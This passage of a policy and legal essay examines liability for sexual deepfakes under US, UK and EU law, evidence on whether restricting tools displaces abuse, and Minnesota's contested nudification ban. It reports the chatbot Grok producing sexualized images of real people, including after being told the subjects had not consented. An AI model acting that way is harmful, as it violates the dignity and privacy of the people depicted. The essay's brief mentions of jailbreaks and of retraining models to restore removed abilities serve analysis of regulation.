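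This rule avoids the main weakness of the purpose tests, which let a company earn money from abuse as long as it never advertises that use. It also avoids the main weakness of a pure capability test, which would ban nearly every good image editor. However, a company can't know in advance which filter a regulator will consider adequate.

However, the EU ban surprisingly does not cover fake pictures of people in ordinary bikinis. It covers realistic images of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the preamble excludes partially nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts. Belgian coverage called the provision the "Grok amendment," yet it would not have applied to most of the swimwear pictures that made Grok notorious. The Take It Down Act has a similar limit. Lawmakers had a reason for this limit, since a wider ban might catch virtual try-on apps, but that may not comfort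 a woman whose colleagues have seen a fake picture of her in a bikini.

### Who would be liable to Nora

Nora is 20, so the rules for adult victims apply. Her classmate used a nudification website to make a fake nude of her and posted it on a social network.

Under the Take It Down Act, the classmate would have committed a crime by publishing the picture if it looked real and he either meant to harm Nora or did harm her. The social network would have 48 hours to remove the picture after she sent a valid request, and would have to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Act would give her no claim against the website's operator, the model developer, the advertising network or the payment firm.

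If California law applied, she could sue the classmate for damages. She could also sue the operator for knowingly helping him. The firms that hosted the website or processed its payments would risk liability if they received a notice with evidence and ignored it for 30 days, though they could raise Section 230 as a defense, as an app store could. The developer of the underlying open-weight model would probably not be liable, because it had no continuing relationship with the website and may not have known the site existed.

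In England, the classmate would commit a crime as soon as he made the picture, even if he looked at it once, deleted it and told nobody. Neither American law would punish that. The operator could go to prison for up to three years. A clause in the website's terms requiring consent would hardly count as taking all reasonable steps, since the operator never checked. The offense applies to British citizens and companies acting abroad, but a foreign operator who stays away from Britain faces little risk in practice. The hosting company would not be liable until it knew what it was storing.

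The result in the EU is almost the reverse. The operator would have marketed a prohibited system and could owe a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The AI Act would not cover the classmate, because its rules for users exclude anyone acting for personal, non-professional reasons. Nora would have to rely on her own country's criminal law. A separate EU directive requires every member state to criminalize publishing sexually explicit deepfakes, but gives them until June 2027.

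The model developer might also escape the EU ban, which covers AI systems. The AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface. A company that published only the weights could argue that the website's operator built the system. App stores could argue something similar, because the ban applies to whoever first puts a system on the European market, normally its developer. Nora would not receive any of the fine, though the regulation does not stop her from suing under national law for the violation of her privacy or dignity.

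### Objections to dividing responsibility

When everybody is responsible, each party can shift the blame to another. Apple and Google already did this without shared liability in their replies to the Tech Transparency Project's tests. A law that gave every party a vague duty to prevent deepfakes would encourage more blame-shifting.

The remedy is to give each party its own duty, as the British laws mostly do. A toolmaker charged under section 99 cannot defend itself by proving that the classmate was guilty too. For compensation, courts can use joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole amount from any responsible party and leaves the parties to divide it among themselves. The bank rules similarly make the victim's own bank pay first. The drawback is that the richest defendant can end up paying for everyone. If Nora won against both the social network and an untraceable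 website, the network would pay the website's share as well.

While the EU was drafting its ban, the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch argued in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) that makers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when somebody else misuses their system or jailbreaks it (tricks it into ignoring its safeguards). AlgorithmWatch was especially worried about open-source projects and asked for a clear allocation of liability. The final law grants part of this by requiring only reasonable measures and taking account of how a maker released its system, including as open source. But makers must still plan for foreseeable jailbreaks that need no serious technical work, and take reasonable steps to correct those that people report.

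Shared duties may also favor large companies. Google and OpenAI already have the filters and lawyers that such a law would require, so it would cost them relatively little but burden their smaller rivals. The AI Act softens this for small and medium-sized companies by capping their fines at the lower of the two limits. A start-up with revenue of €1 million would face at most €70,000. The 2026 amendment extends that relief to somewhat larger companies, but only for lesser violations. One of these companies with revenue of €100 million could still owe €35 million, or 35% of its revenue, for marketing a banned system, while a very large company could owe no more than 7%. The maximum is unlikely in practice because regulators must consider a smaller company's finances when they set a penalty, but investors may still notice it.

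Overlapping rules can also lead companies to block too much. A firm that operates everywhere has to consider British, EU and Californian law as well as Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, and the simplest policy is to apply the strictest rules to everyone. The Take It Down Act gives platforms another reason to remove too much, because it protects them when they remove a lawful picture in good faith and sets no penalty for doing so.

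Adding more layers of checks stops more abuse but also blocks more legitimate requests. Suppose five companies in a chain each run a check that stops half of the abusive requests reaching it and wrongly refuses 2% of the legitimate ones. If the checks make their mistakes independently, only about 3% of the abuse gets through all five, but the chain also turns away almost 10% of legitimate requests. Real filters tend to miss the same things, so more abuse would get through, and their wrongful refusals would probably overlap too, so fewer legitimate requests would be turned away.

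The drawbacks of liability are greatest when a company has to judge something it can't see. A payment firm knows only the merchant and the amount, so if the law held it liable for every abusive image, its safest course would be to drop any customer that sells image editing. California's rule suits such a firm better because the 30-day period starts only when somebody sends the firm evidence about a particular service.

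## Whether restricting the tools reduces the abuse

Most of the duties lawmakers now place on toolmakers and distributors rest on the assumption that people will make fewer deepfakes if the tools are harder to get. The face-swapping developers who thought deepfakes would spread whatever they did would disagree, because in their view an abuser who loses one tool finds another. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it. They argue that extra effort puts off casual users, and that many of the people who make sexual deepfakes are minors with little technical skill.

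If restricting a tool only moves abuse to other tools, those tools should gain about as many abusive users as the restricted one loses, and total abuse should soon return to its old level. If the extra effort deters some people, other tools should gain far fewer abusive users, and the people who stop should mostly be the least committed. In that case, abuse should also surge whenever somebody makes a tool much easier to use.

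Each side cites evidence from other markets. Kamachee and colleagues cite research in which legal sales rose by 11% to 14% after search engines removed links to pirated copies. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites research on two American laws passed in 2018 against online sex trafficking. Two large sites for sex advertisements closed, but within months there were more advertisements and more visitors to offshore sites. Neither market closely resembles the one for deepfakes. A film pirate can buy the film instead, and someone who sells sex for a living has to advertise somewhere. A boy who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful substitute, but he loses very little by dropping the idea.

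### Fewer images or fewer offenders

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the number of people who make abusive deepfakes with the number of deepfakes they make. A restriction can greatly reduce the first while barely reducing the second, because a few people make so many. Suppose 1,000 casual users make one image each and ten practiced producers make 500 each, for a total of 6,000 images. A restriction that stops 800 of the casual users cuts the number of offenders by 79% but the number of images by only 13%. If the producers then made 20% more, the total would be 6,200, which is more than before the restriction.

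The total is a poor measure of suffering, though, because a fake nude that goes around a school probably hurts the girl in it more than one more fake hurts a film star. Keeping 800 people, many of them teenagers, from committing a serious wrong also has some value in itself.

Casual users can also get help from producers. On the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, requests for pictures of non-celebrities outnumbered requests for celebrities nearly three to one. A boy whom an app turned away could post his classmate's photo there, but he would have to know about the board, show the photo to strangers and hope that one of them made the picture. That is more trouble than typing a sentence into Grok. The producers on the board also attracted new requests and taught other people to fill them, so stopping a few producers might also reduce the number of pictures that other people make.

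Making the tools harder to get probably reduces fraud less than it reduces sexual abuse by teenagers. A criminal who expects to steal thousands of pounds with a cloned voice has good reason to spend an afternoon looking for another voice-cloning tool.

### Two ways to judge a restriction

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, describe misuse as a chain in which someone gets a capability, misuses it and causes harm, and others then respond. Societies usually intervene late in the chain, by removing harmful material or punishing the offender, because by then they can see what the person did. Restricting the capability itself is blunter, and Anderljung and Hazell think it is more likely to be justified if later measures work badly, if the harm is large, or if the restriction hardly affects legitimate users. They name DeepNude as a capability that it would be better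 not to have. They are more doubtful about filtering the prompts sent to general image generators, and expect such filters to block many more innocent requests than abusive ones.

They also propose judging a restriction by multiplying two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is the share of misuse that the restriction prevents divided by the share of legitimate use it prevents. (The paper first defines this ratio upside down, but its formula puts misuse on top.) The product is the harm prevented for each unit of legitimate value lost, so a restriction does more good than harm if the product is above 1.

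In the earlier example, 95% of the nudification app's images were nonconsensual, compared with 0.2% of the general editor's. Suppose that an abusive image does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one does good, and that a filter on the editor would stop 60% of abusive requests and 1% of the others.

| Restriction | Value ratio | Targetedness ratio | Product | Product if 90% of the blocked abuse moves elsewhere |
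|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the nudification app | 1,900 | 1 | 1,900 | 190 |
| Ban on the general editor | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Filter on the general editor | 0.2 | 60 | 12 | 1.2 |

Displacement hardly affects the case for banning the app, because the ban destroys almost nothing of value. It matters a great deal for the filter, which would do more harm than good if more than about 92% of the blocked abuse moved to other tools. The last column assumes that ordinary customers refused by the filter give up. If they also go elsewhere, the filter harms them less and the case for it is stronger.

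Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, ask a narrower question, which is how much open-weight models add to the harm that people could already do with closed models or older technology. They call this addition the marginal risk. They reviewed seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found that six had left out or only partly completed some of the steps needed to show it. Their method has six steps, which they work through for sexual deepfakes:

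1. Identify the threat. Individuals and organized groups make sexual images of people they know and of public figures.
2. Estimate the risk without open-weight models. Photoshop and face-swapping programs already made such images possible, and by 2020 people had used a bot on the messaging app Telegram to make more than 100,000 of them.
3. List the existing defenses. Social networks can remove the images, and a nonprofit service called Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known ones across several networks. These defenses work only after somebody has made the image.
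4. Look for evidence of added risk. People can adapt an open-weight model to depict one particular person, and once they share the result, somebody with no expertise can use it. Kapoor and colleagues found several real cases that had done clear harm.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself. Many of these models run on a laptop or a phone, so keeping them out of circulation is generally not feasible. Acting against models tailored for abuse is feasible, and so is acting against the spread of the images.
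6. State the uncertainties. Even if every future model were safe, people would go on misusing the old ones, and abuse might move to small, anonymous or encrypted services.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open-weight models add considerable risk of sexual deepfakes and that defending against it looks hard. (For AI that searches software for security flaws, they found that the added risk was low.)

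The result depends on what the models are compared with. Kapoor and colleagues note that the developer of a closed model can enforce safeguards. xAI largely failed to do that in the first week of January 2026, so an open-weight model added little for anyone who only wanted a picture of a neighbor in a bikini. The same model adds a lot compared with a well-guarded editor. Comparing each new model with those already public can also mislead, because every release can look harmless next to the previous one while ten releases together change a great deal. The method leaves out the benefits of openness, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, so it is not enough to decide whether a developer should release a model.

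### Grok before and after the restrictions

Within a few weeks, Grok became much easier to misuse and then somewhat harder. At the peak in early January, people used it thousands of times an hour to digitally undress others in its public replies, according to Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

The surge on Grok supports the view that making abuse harder reduces it. Nudification websites had been cheap and plentiful for years, so anyone determined to undress a stranger in a photo could already have done it. Many of Grok's users had apparently not bothered until it took one sentence on a network they already used. Elon Musk had also publicized the feature, and users could see others joining in, so ease was not the only cause.

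On January 9, X limited use of Grok's account to paying subscribers, but anybody could still use X's own edit button and Grok's separate website and app. By March 19, only paying subscribers could use the image generator on the website and app.

Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok after X announced further curbs on the chatbot on January 14. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that Grok still made sexualized images in some cases, even when the reporters told it that the people pictured had not consented, were vulnerable or would be humiliated. But Grok's public account was no longer producing them in such large numbers, according to the version of the report in the Irish Examiner, *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Months later, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexual deepfakes of famous women. xAI removed the ones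 WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

The January counts covered public posts, the nine reporters tested whether the chatbot would comply, and WIRED looked for examples. None of these findings shows how much total abuse fell, because nobody outside the company knows how many images people made privately before or after the restrictions, and nobody tracked whether users moved to other services. The end of the mass public posting still matters, because Grok had been posting the pictures where a woman's friends and colleagues could see them. It probably also reduced the number of casual offenders, since people could no longer join in by replying to a post.

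Minnesota's ban on nudification tools could have produced better evidence, because it changed Grok in one state around a known date. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI disabled nudification for users there after August 1, and that moderation of their image-editing requests increased by more than 10%. xAI supplied both facts while it was suing to overturn the law. The percentage is little help in measuring abuse. If Grok had been blocking 100 of every 1,000 edits, a 10% increase would mean blocking 110, and the extra ten could be abusive or harmless. Nobody has reported how many Minnesotans switched to another app. The change does suggest that xAI's existing rules, which already forbade users to nudify real people, had not been enough.

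Three countries blocked Grok altogether: Indonesia for about three weeks, Malaysia for twelve days and the Philippines for five. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X announced its curbs, according to a Reuters report on LexisNexis. The blocks may have given these governments some bargaining power, but no published count shows how they affected abuse. They also overlapped with X's own restrictions of January 14, so it would be difficult to separate their effects even with a good count. And a block in Indonesia does not stop people in other countries from using Grok to digitally undress Indonesian women.

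### The closure of Mr. Deepfakes

The best evidence for displacement comes from the closure of a forum, Mr. Deepfakes, rather than a generator. The forum closed in early May 2025, and its operators said that a "critical service provider" had cut it off. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act on April 28. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two events as one shock and examined what happened on three other sites between November 2024 and September 2025. One was 4chan, and they do not name the other two, partly to avoid sending them visitors.

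To estimate what would have happened without the shock, they used a method called synthetic control. For each sexual deepfake section of a site, they weighted the site's other pornographic sections so that their combined activity matched the deepfake section's before April 28. Any gap between the two after that date is the estimated effect.

Activity was mostly higher than in the synthetic controls. 4chan's request board received 3,294 more posts a week than its control. Of 1,000 opening posts sampled there, 86% were requests for sexual deepfakes. On the first unnamed site, the deepfake section gained 737 posts and 111 newly active contributors a week. The section for AI-generated images on the other site gained 103 posts and 11 contributors, while two related sections showed no clear change. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure moved the activity instead of suppressing it.

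This is good evidence that the closure and the new law did not reduce posting on these sites, but weaker evidence that they caused the increase. On the first unnamed site, activity began to rise in mid-March, before either event. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the law or reacted to a British deadline that month. The 4chan analysis used too few comparison boards to meet the usual standard of statistical significance, however large the effect.

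A more serious problem is that the software was improving. Kamachee and colleagues say that in 2025 video generators crossed the threshold that image generators had crossed in 2022. Sections for ordinary pornography would not have benefited in the same way, so a synthetic control built from them cannot remove the effect of better AI.

The increase also looks too large to have come only from people who had left Mr. Deepfakes. According to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's figures, that forum received 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. The weekly gain on the first unnamed site alone was more than five times that. Unless Mr. Deepfakes had been far busier in its last months, most of the new posts must have come from other people. The closure evidently did not hold back newcomers, which is a different effect from displacing existing users.

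Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro may have missed some displacement. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) examines a campaign to shut down Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment. When internet companies cut the forum off in 2022, its members moved mostly to its own Telegram channels, and a rival forum did not noticeably benefit. If members of Mr. Deepfakes moved to private groups, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro could not have seen them.

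The study also could not test the Take It Down Act's duty to remove images, which took effect in May 2026, after the data end. People who post on such forums are unusually committed, so their behavior is a poor guide to what a 14-year-old does when an app refuses his request.

### Civitai and open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest to restrict, because nobody can withdraw a file that other people have copied. Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of real people before hosts made a serious effort to remove them. Nearly all were on the model-sharing site Civitai, where uploaders had tagged them "Celebrity," and people had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. In a closer study of two popular model families on Civitai and Hugging Face, the researchers identified 2,083 deepfake models, 96% of which depicted women. Not all of the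 women were famous, and one person with a "Celebrity" model had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Download counts don't measure how many images people make, since one person may download a model and never use it while another makes thousands of pictures with it. Hawkins and colleagues made no images themselves, for ethical reasons, so they could not measure how sexual the results were. About 15% of the models were tagged "sexy" and well under 1% were tagged as nude or unsafe for work, but Civitai's rules against sexual images of real people gave uploaders a reason to leave such tags off. The count also excludes models that people share privately.

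Two of the study's findings suggest that hosts have some control over the supply. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the "Celebrity" models, and one had uploaded 975 of them. Civitai also seemed to enforce its ban on realistic depictions of minors, because the researchers found no models designed to make them. The site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child sexual abuse material. It was much less strict about adult women, and thousands of models appeared intended for sexual use. Strict enforcement apparently worked on the site, though the forbidden models may have circulated elsewhere.

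In May 2025, under pressure from new laws and payment processors, Civitai banned all models built to reproduce real people. Users organized to save more than 5,000 of them and upload them to Hugging Face. Kamachee and colleagues note that some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) treats the episode as proof that a host cannot fully recall models once it has let people share them.

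That is true, but 5,000 is only about a seventh of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, so most of the models did not reappear in that collection. Many people kept private copies, though, and at least one website archives what Civitai deletes. The ban probably made it harder for a casual user to find a model of a particular woman, but it did not stop practiced users. In early 2026 thousands of adapted models were still circulating on the 4chan board, and Cui and colleagues traced more than 40% of its sexual deepfake images to the Stable Diffusion family. The ban also matters less as editing improves, because newer tools, such as those that AI Forensics tested on Hugging Face, need only a photo and a short request.

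Even practiced users make less of what is harder to produce. Cui and colleagues found that two-thirds of the sexual deepfakes on the board were still images. They think this is because video takes more resources. A common image model needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, whereas the popular video model Wan needs 24, more than many home computers have.

### What a developer can decide before release

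Users can remove many of the safeguards that come with an open-weight model, so a developer's most important choices come before release. Stability AI's image models provide an accidental comparison. The company trained the first version of Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, on web images that included pornography. For version 2, later that year, it filtered adult images out of the training data. Users complained, and it appears to have stopped filtering them out for the next major model, SDXL, in 2023. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for sexual material connected with each:

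| Model | Search results for sexual images | Variants tagged as sexual |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | More than 179,000 | 37,075 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 128 | 186 |
| SDXL | More than 300,000 | 19,015 |

These figures cover all sexual images, including pictures of people who do not exist. Filtering probably explains much of the difference, though users also complained that version 2 was bad at drawing celebrities and imitating artists. But the table does not show that filtering prevented much abuse, because anybody who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1. A developer would probably prevent more abuse by filtering the data for the first model that makes a new kind of abuse easy, since users would have no older model to use instead.

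A filter on training data also has to work well to reduce abuse. Alibaba, which developed Wan, reported that it had filtered sexual material from its training data, but gave no details. Cui and colleagues nonetheless traced two-thirds of the videos on the 4chan board to Wan.

Developers can also train a finished model to lose its ability to produce sexual images, although users can often partly restore that ability with further training. Before publishing the model, developers can test how much work it takes to restore the ability. They can also offer the model through their own servers first, watch how people misuse it, and release the weights later or not at all. Kamachee and colleagues checked the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video models and found no mention of a staged release or of any attempt after training to remove a model's ability to produce sexual content. They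 wrote to all ten developers and received one short reply. Some of the developers may have done more than they reported, but they have given outsiders no way to find out which precautions work.

A developer may reasonably fear that if it alone takes precautions, users will choose a rival's model, as they turned away from Stable Diffusion 2. This is a reason to apply the same rule to every developer, but it doesn't show that precautions are useless.

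### Evidence that would decide between the predictions

The new bans took effect on different dates in different places, so researchers can measure displacement properly. They could compare visits to nudification websites from Minnesota with visits from a similar state, such as Wisconsin, before and after August 1, 2026. They would also need the number of abusive requests Grok refused in Minnesota, which only xAI can provide. If the websites gained roughly as many requests as Grok refused, the abuse would have moved. If they gained a tenth as many, most of the users would have given up. The British ban of June 2026 and the EU ban of December allow similar comparisons between countries.

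Companies could also study what users do after a refusal. Their records would show whether a person gives up, rewords the request or closes the account, but not whether the person switches to another company's app. Researchers could find that out by anonymously surveying teenagers every year about whether they had made a sexual deepfake, which tool they had used, and what they did if it refused. The survey would also cover images that people never post, which counts of public material miss.

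Researchers would need to know offenders' ages to find out whether restrictions deter children in particular. If the friction view is right, fewer people under 18 should offend after a ban, even if practiced adults keep the total number of images high. Schools and police already collect some of this information, but their figures could rise while abuse falls, because more victims report abuse once they learn that somebody can help.

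## Whether banning the tool restricts free speech

A ban that prevents much abuse can still fail in an American court if it restricts too much speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects pictures as well as words, including many that are fake or offensive. Minnesota was the first state to ban nudification tools outright, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. The lawsuit over its law is therefore an early test of whether a legislature can keep such software from the public.

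### What Minnesota banned

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, usually called HF 1606, bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users "nudify" an image or video, or from doing it for them. To nudify means to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that an original, unaltered image did not show. The result must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" the body part is that person's. The ban applies regardless of consent, the owner's knowledge, or whether anyone shares the picture.

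The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person in the picture can sue for up to three times her actual losses, including mental anguish, as well as punitive damages, legal fees and a court order. The law also forbids advertising such a service.

Minnesota's criminal code defines "intimate part" broadly, to include the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. The Minnesota Attorney General told the court that the law applies if software alters a photo of a fully clothed person to show them in a Speedo. On that reading, it covers many of the swimwear pictures that made Grok notorious, which the EU ban and the Take It Down Act mostly don't cover. This breadth also makes the law easier to challenge, because a fake picture of a shirtless man may count too.

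### Ease of use as a legal line

The ban does not apply when a service "requires the technical skill of a user to nudify an image or video." The law defines technical skill as "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment by a human creator" who directs, shapes or controls the result.

Whether a tool is legal therefore depends partly on how hard it is to use. The Reddit script of 2017 would probably be exempt because its users had to understand the code, while DeepNude would be illegal. FakeApp is harder to classify because it required patience and hundreds of photos but no technical knowledge. A program could lose its exemption if an update added a one-click button.

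This rule suits the view that easy deepfake generators are dangerous because they let untrained people harm others. An early brief from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026), describes the targets as tools that automate the creation of images. Grok is not exempt just because a user can get better results by writing an elaborate prompt, since the service must require skill. A company whose filters are so good that only an expert can trick them could argue that its product now requires technical skill to nudify anyone. A court might reply that getting past a filter is not the same as shaping a picture.

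Under the exemption, the ban does not cover a skilled abuser's tools, although his victim may suffer just as much. A separate bill, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5271* (2026), would instead have made it a crime to nudify an image of another person.

### xAI's case against the law

xAI called HF 1606 "an overbroad, content-based ban on free speech" in its complaint, which Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) quotes. A law is content-based if it depends on what speech says or shows. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such a law, which means that the state must have a compelling reason for it and no less restrictive way to achieve the same end. Few laws survive this. Someone has to look at the picture to tell whether a tool has broken HF 1606, so xAI has a strong argument that the law is content-based.

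An overbroad law bans too much lawful speech along with the speech it is allowed to ban. xAI argues that HF 1606 covers pictures without nudity and pictures of consenting adults, and that it has no exception for politics, journalism, art, science, education, medicine or religion. One of xAI's examples is a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman.

The company also objects that it would be liable without knowing about an image or intending it. *Smith v. California*, a 1959 Supreme Court decision, supports this objection. A Los Angeles ordinance punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The Court struck it down because booksellers would sell only the books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books too. The comparison is imperfect, partly because the ordinance was a criminal law. Also, a bookseller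 can't read every book, whereas xAI makes each picture and can check it automatically.

Strict liability could still suppress lawful pictures. Suppose Minnesotans make a million edits a month to photos of people. A thousand of these are attempts to nudify somebody, and the company's filter stops 99% of them. The ten that get through could cost the company up to $5 million in penalties. A court might impose far less, but if the company earns only $100,000 a month from these edits, it may decide to block them all, including the 999,000 lawful ones. xAI predicted a similar effect in its complaint, writing that the law would affect satire and restored family photographs because the company would have to limit its services in the state, according to MPR News (2026).

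xAI proposed existing laws, such as Minnesota's deepfake statute and the Take It Down Act, as a less restrictive alternative. These laws act after an image exists, so they are less restrictive mainly because they prevent less.

On August 18 the US Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government comment on a case between other parties. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department argued that Minnesota's law, HF 1606, reaches further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. The department took no position on whether the judge should block the law. A state may usually go further than Congress unless Congress forbids it, so the first point does not show that HF 1606 violates freedom of speech. The second concerns industrial policy. The criticism from free-speech groups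 is harder to dismiss, and *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression thought some of the law's language went too far.

### The state's answer

Minnesota's lawyers reply that Grok is a tool that users make pictures with, so xAI is not itself speaking, and any right to make those pictures belongs to the users. They add that xAI can't sue on the users' behalf, because its own rules forbid nudifying real people, so its interests conflict with those of anyone who wants to do so.

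This last argument leaves out the customers whose lawful edits xAI might block to avoid penalties. xAI shares an interest with them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida chatbot case, the judge let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's output, though she was not ready to say that the output was speech. Law professor Jeff Kosseff discussed with MPR News (2026) whether the right belongs to the company, the person who writes the prompt or the person who receives the image.

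Victims suing xAI for damages say that the company itself creates the images, while Minnesota attributes them to users. If xAI claimed the images as its own speech, it would strengthen its position in Minnesota but undercut any claim under Section 230 that users had provided them. Minnesota's position is at least consistent with the victims', because a company can produce a picture without expressing anything, as a photo lab does when it prints a customer's photos.

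The state also argues that HF 1606 regulates conduct, namely whether a tool may have a certain feature. The exemption supports this argument, because the same picture is lawful if a skilled person makes it in Photoshop. But a government can restrict speech by restricting the materials people need for it. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), which xAI cites, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The Attorney General correctly answers that the newspaper was itself speaking, but a ban on selling ink to the public would have raised much the same problem.

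If a court accepts that the law is content-neutral, it will apply intermediate scrutiny. The state would then have to show that the law serves a substantial interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary. xAI concedes that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes without consent, so the argument would mostly be about how many lawful pictures the ban keeps people from making.

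The Attorney General says that banning the tool prevents little lawful expression, since consenting adults can take their own nude photos. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), a federal appeals court used similar reasoning about a law against breaking digital locks. The plaintiffs gave the example of a fifth-grade teacher who needed to copy a scene from a DVD for a lesson, and the court answered that she could play the disc and fast-forward to the scene.

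The state's claim that the law exempts satire is less convincing. Its lawyers argue that HF 1606 covers only realistic images, while parody is speech nobody could take as fact. But the law's test is whether people would believe that the body part is the person's, not whether they would believe the scene. A viewer might know that a senator never entered a boxing ring and still assume that the bare chest in the picture is his. The Attorney General could promise not to sue over such a picture, but the senator could still sue.

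Minnesota's best argument may rest on xAI's choice to bring a facial challenge, which attacks the whole law instead of one use of it. To win, xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The Attorney General says the law can plainly apply to child sexual abuse images, obscenity and revenge porn, and points out that xAI never estimated how many lawful pictures were at risk.

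The list somewhat overstates the state's legal support. The Attorney General cites *State v. Casillas* (2020) to show that the Constitution does not protect revenge porn, but the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's revenge-porn law under strict scrutiny, partly because the law required a lack of consent and contained several exemptions, limits that HF 1606 lacks. The state has firmer support on sexual images of children. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota upheld a conviction over an image that put a real girl's face on an adult's body, although it too applied strict scrutiny.

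Finally, the state argues that xAI can simply adjust its product, because an xAI employee said in a declaration that the company could disable the feature selectively. It is unclear how much that would remove. The state's lawyers treat the feature as nudification, but their brief also quotes the declaration as calling it an "image-editing feature." Lawful users would lose almost nothing if xAI can turn off only nudification, but a great deal if it has to turn off image editing.

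### What the courts have decided

The judge in the case is Donovan Frank of the federal district court in Minnesota. The dates come mostly from AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* and court documents.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| July 27 | xAI sues Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison | |
| July 31 | Frank denies a temporary restraining order, an emergency block | xAI waited until three days before the law took effect to ask for one |
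| September 4 | Frank denies a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law during the lawsuit; xAI appeals | Delay, no irreparable harm, and a balance of harms that favored the state |
| By September 9 | Frank refuses to block the law during the appeal | The same delay and lack of irreparable harm |
| October 2 | The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit halts enforcement during the appeal | None, in an order of one sentence |

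No court in this dispute has ruled on whether the law is constitutional, a question Frank left for later. Frank's July *Order* (2026) concerned only timing. Governor Tim Walz had signed the law on May 7, and Frank thought that a company facing immediate harm would have sued sooner. In September he also weighed the harm to victims, and Klasfeld's quotations show that he relied on the estimate of 3 million sexualized Grok images. That estimate defined "sexualized" so broadly that it exaggerates how much Grok output the state could ban without difficulty, though the harm to many victims was real.

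On appeal, xAI disputed that it had delayed and said that Grok had "rigorous protections" against such images, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The appeals judges may have thought that xAI would probably win its free-speech claim, which courts normally consider before granting an injunction, or they may have disagreed with Frank about the delay. The court does not grant such requests automatically. In February it had refused to block Minnesota's law on election deepfakes, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026).

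The order may also protect only xAI, which had asked Frank to stop the state from enforcing the law against the company. An injunction normally binds only the parties to a case, so the state might still be able to act against a nudification website, and a victim might be able to bring her own suit. Minnesota could enforce the law against xAI for only about nine weeks, which gives researchers little time to measure its effect on abuse.

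### Whether software is speech

American courts have argued since the 1990s about whether the First Amendment protects software. The early cases concerned encryption, which the US government then treated as a munition. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as a graduate student and needed a license to publish its source code, the text that programmers write and read. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999 and held that source code is speech. The court then withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never produced a ruling.

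Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also recognized that code makes computers do things, and that the government may have more room to regulate what the code does.

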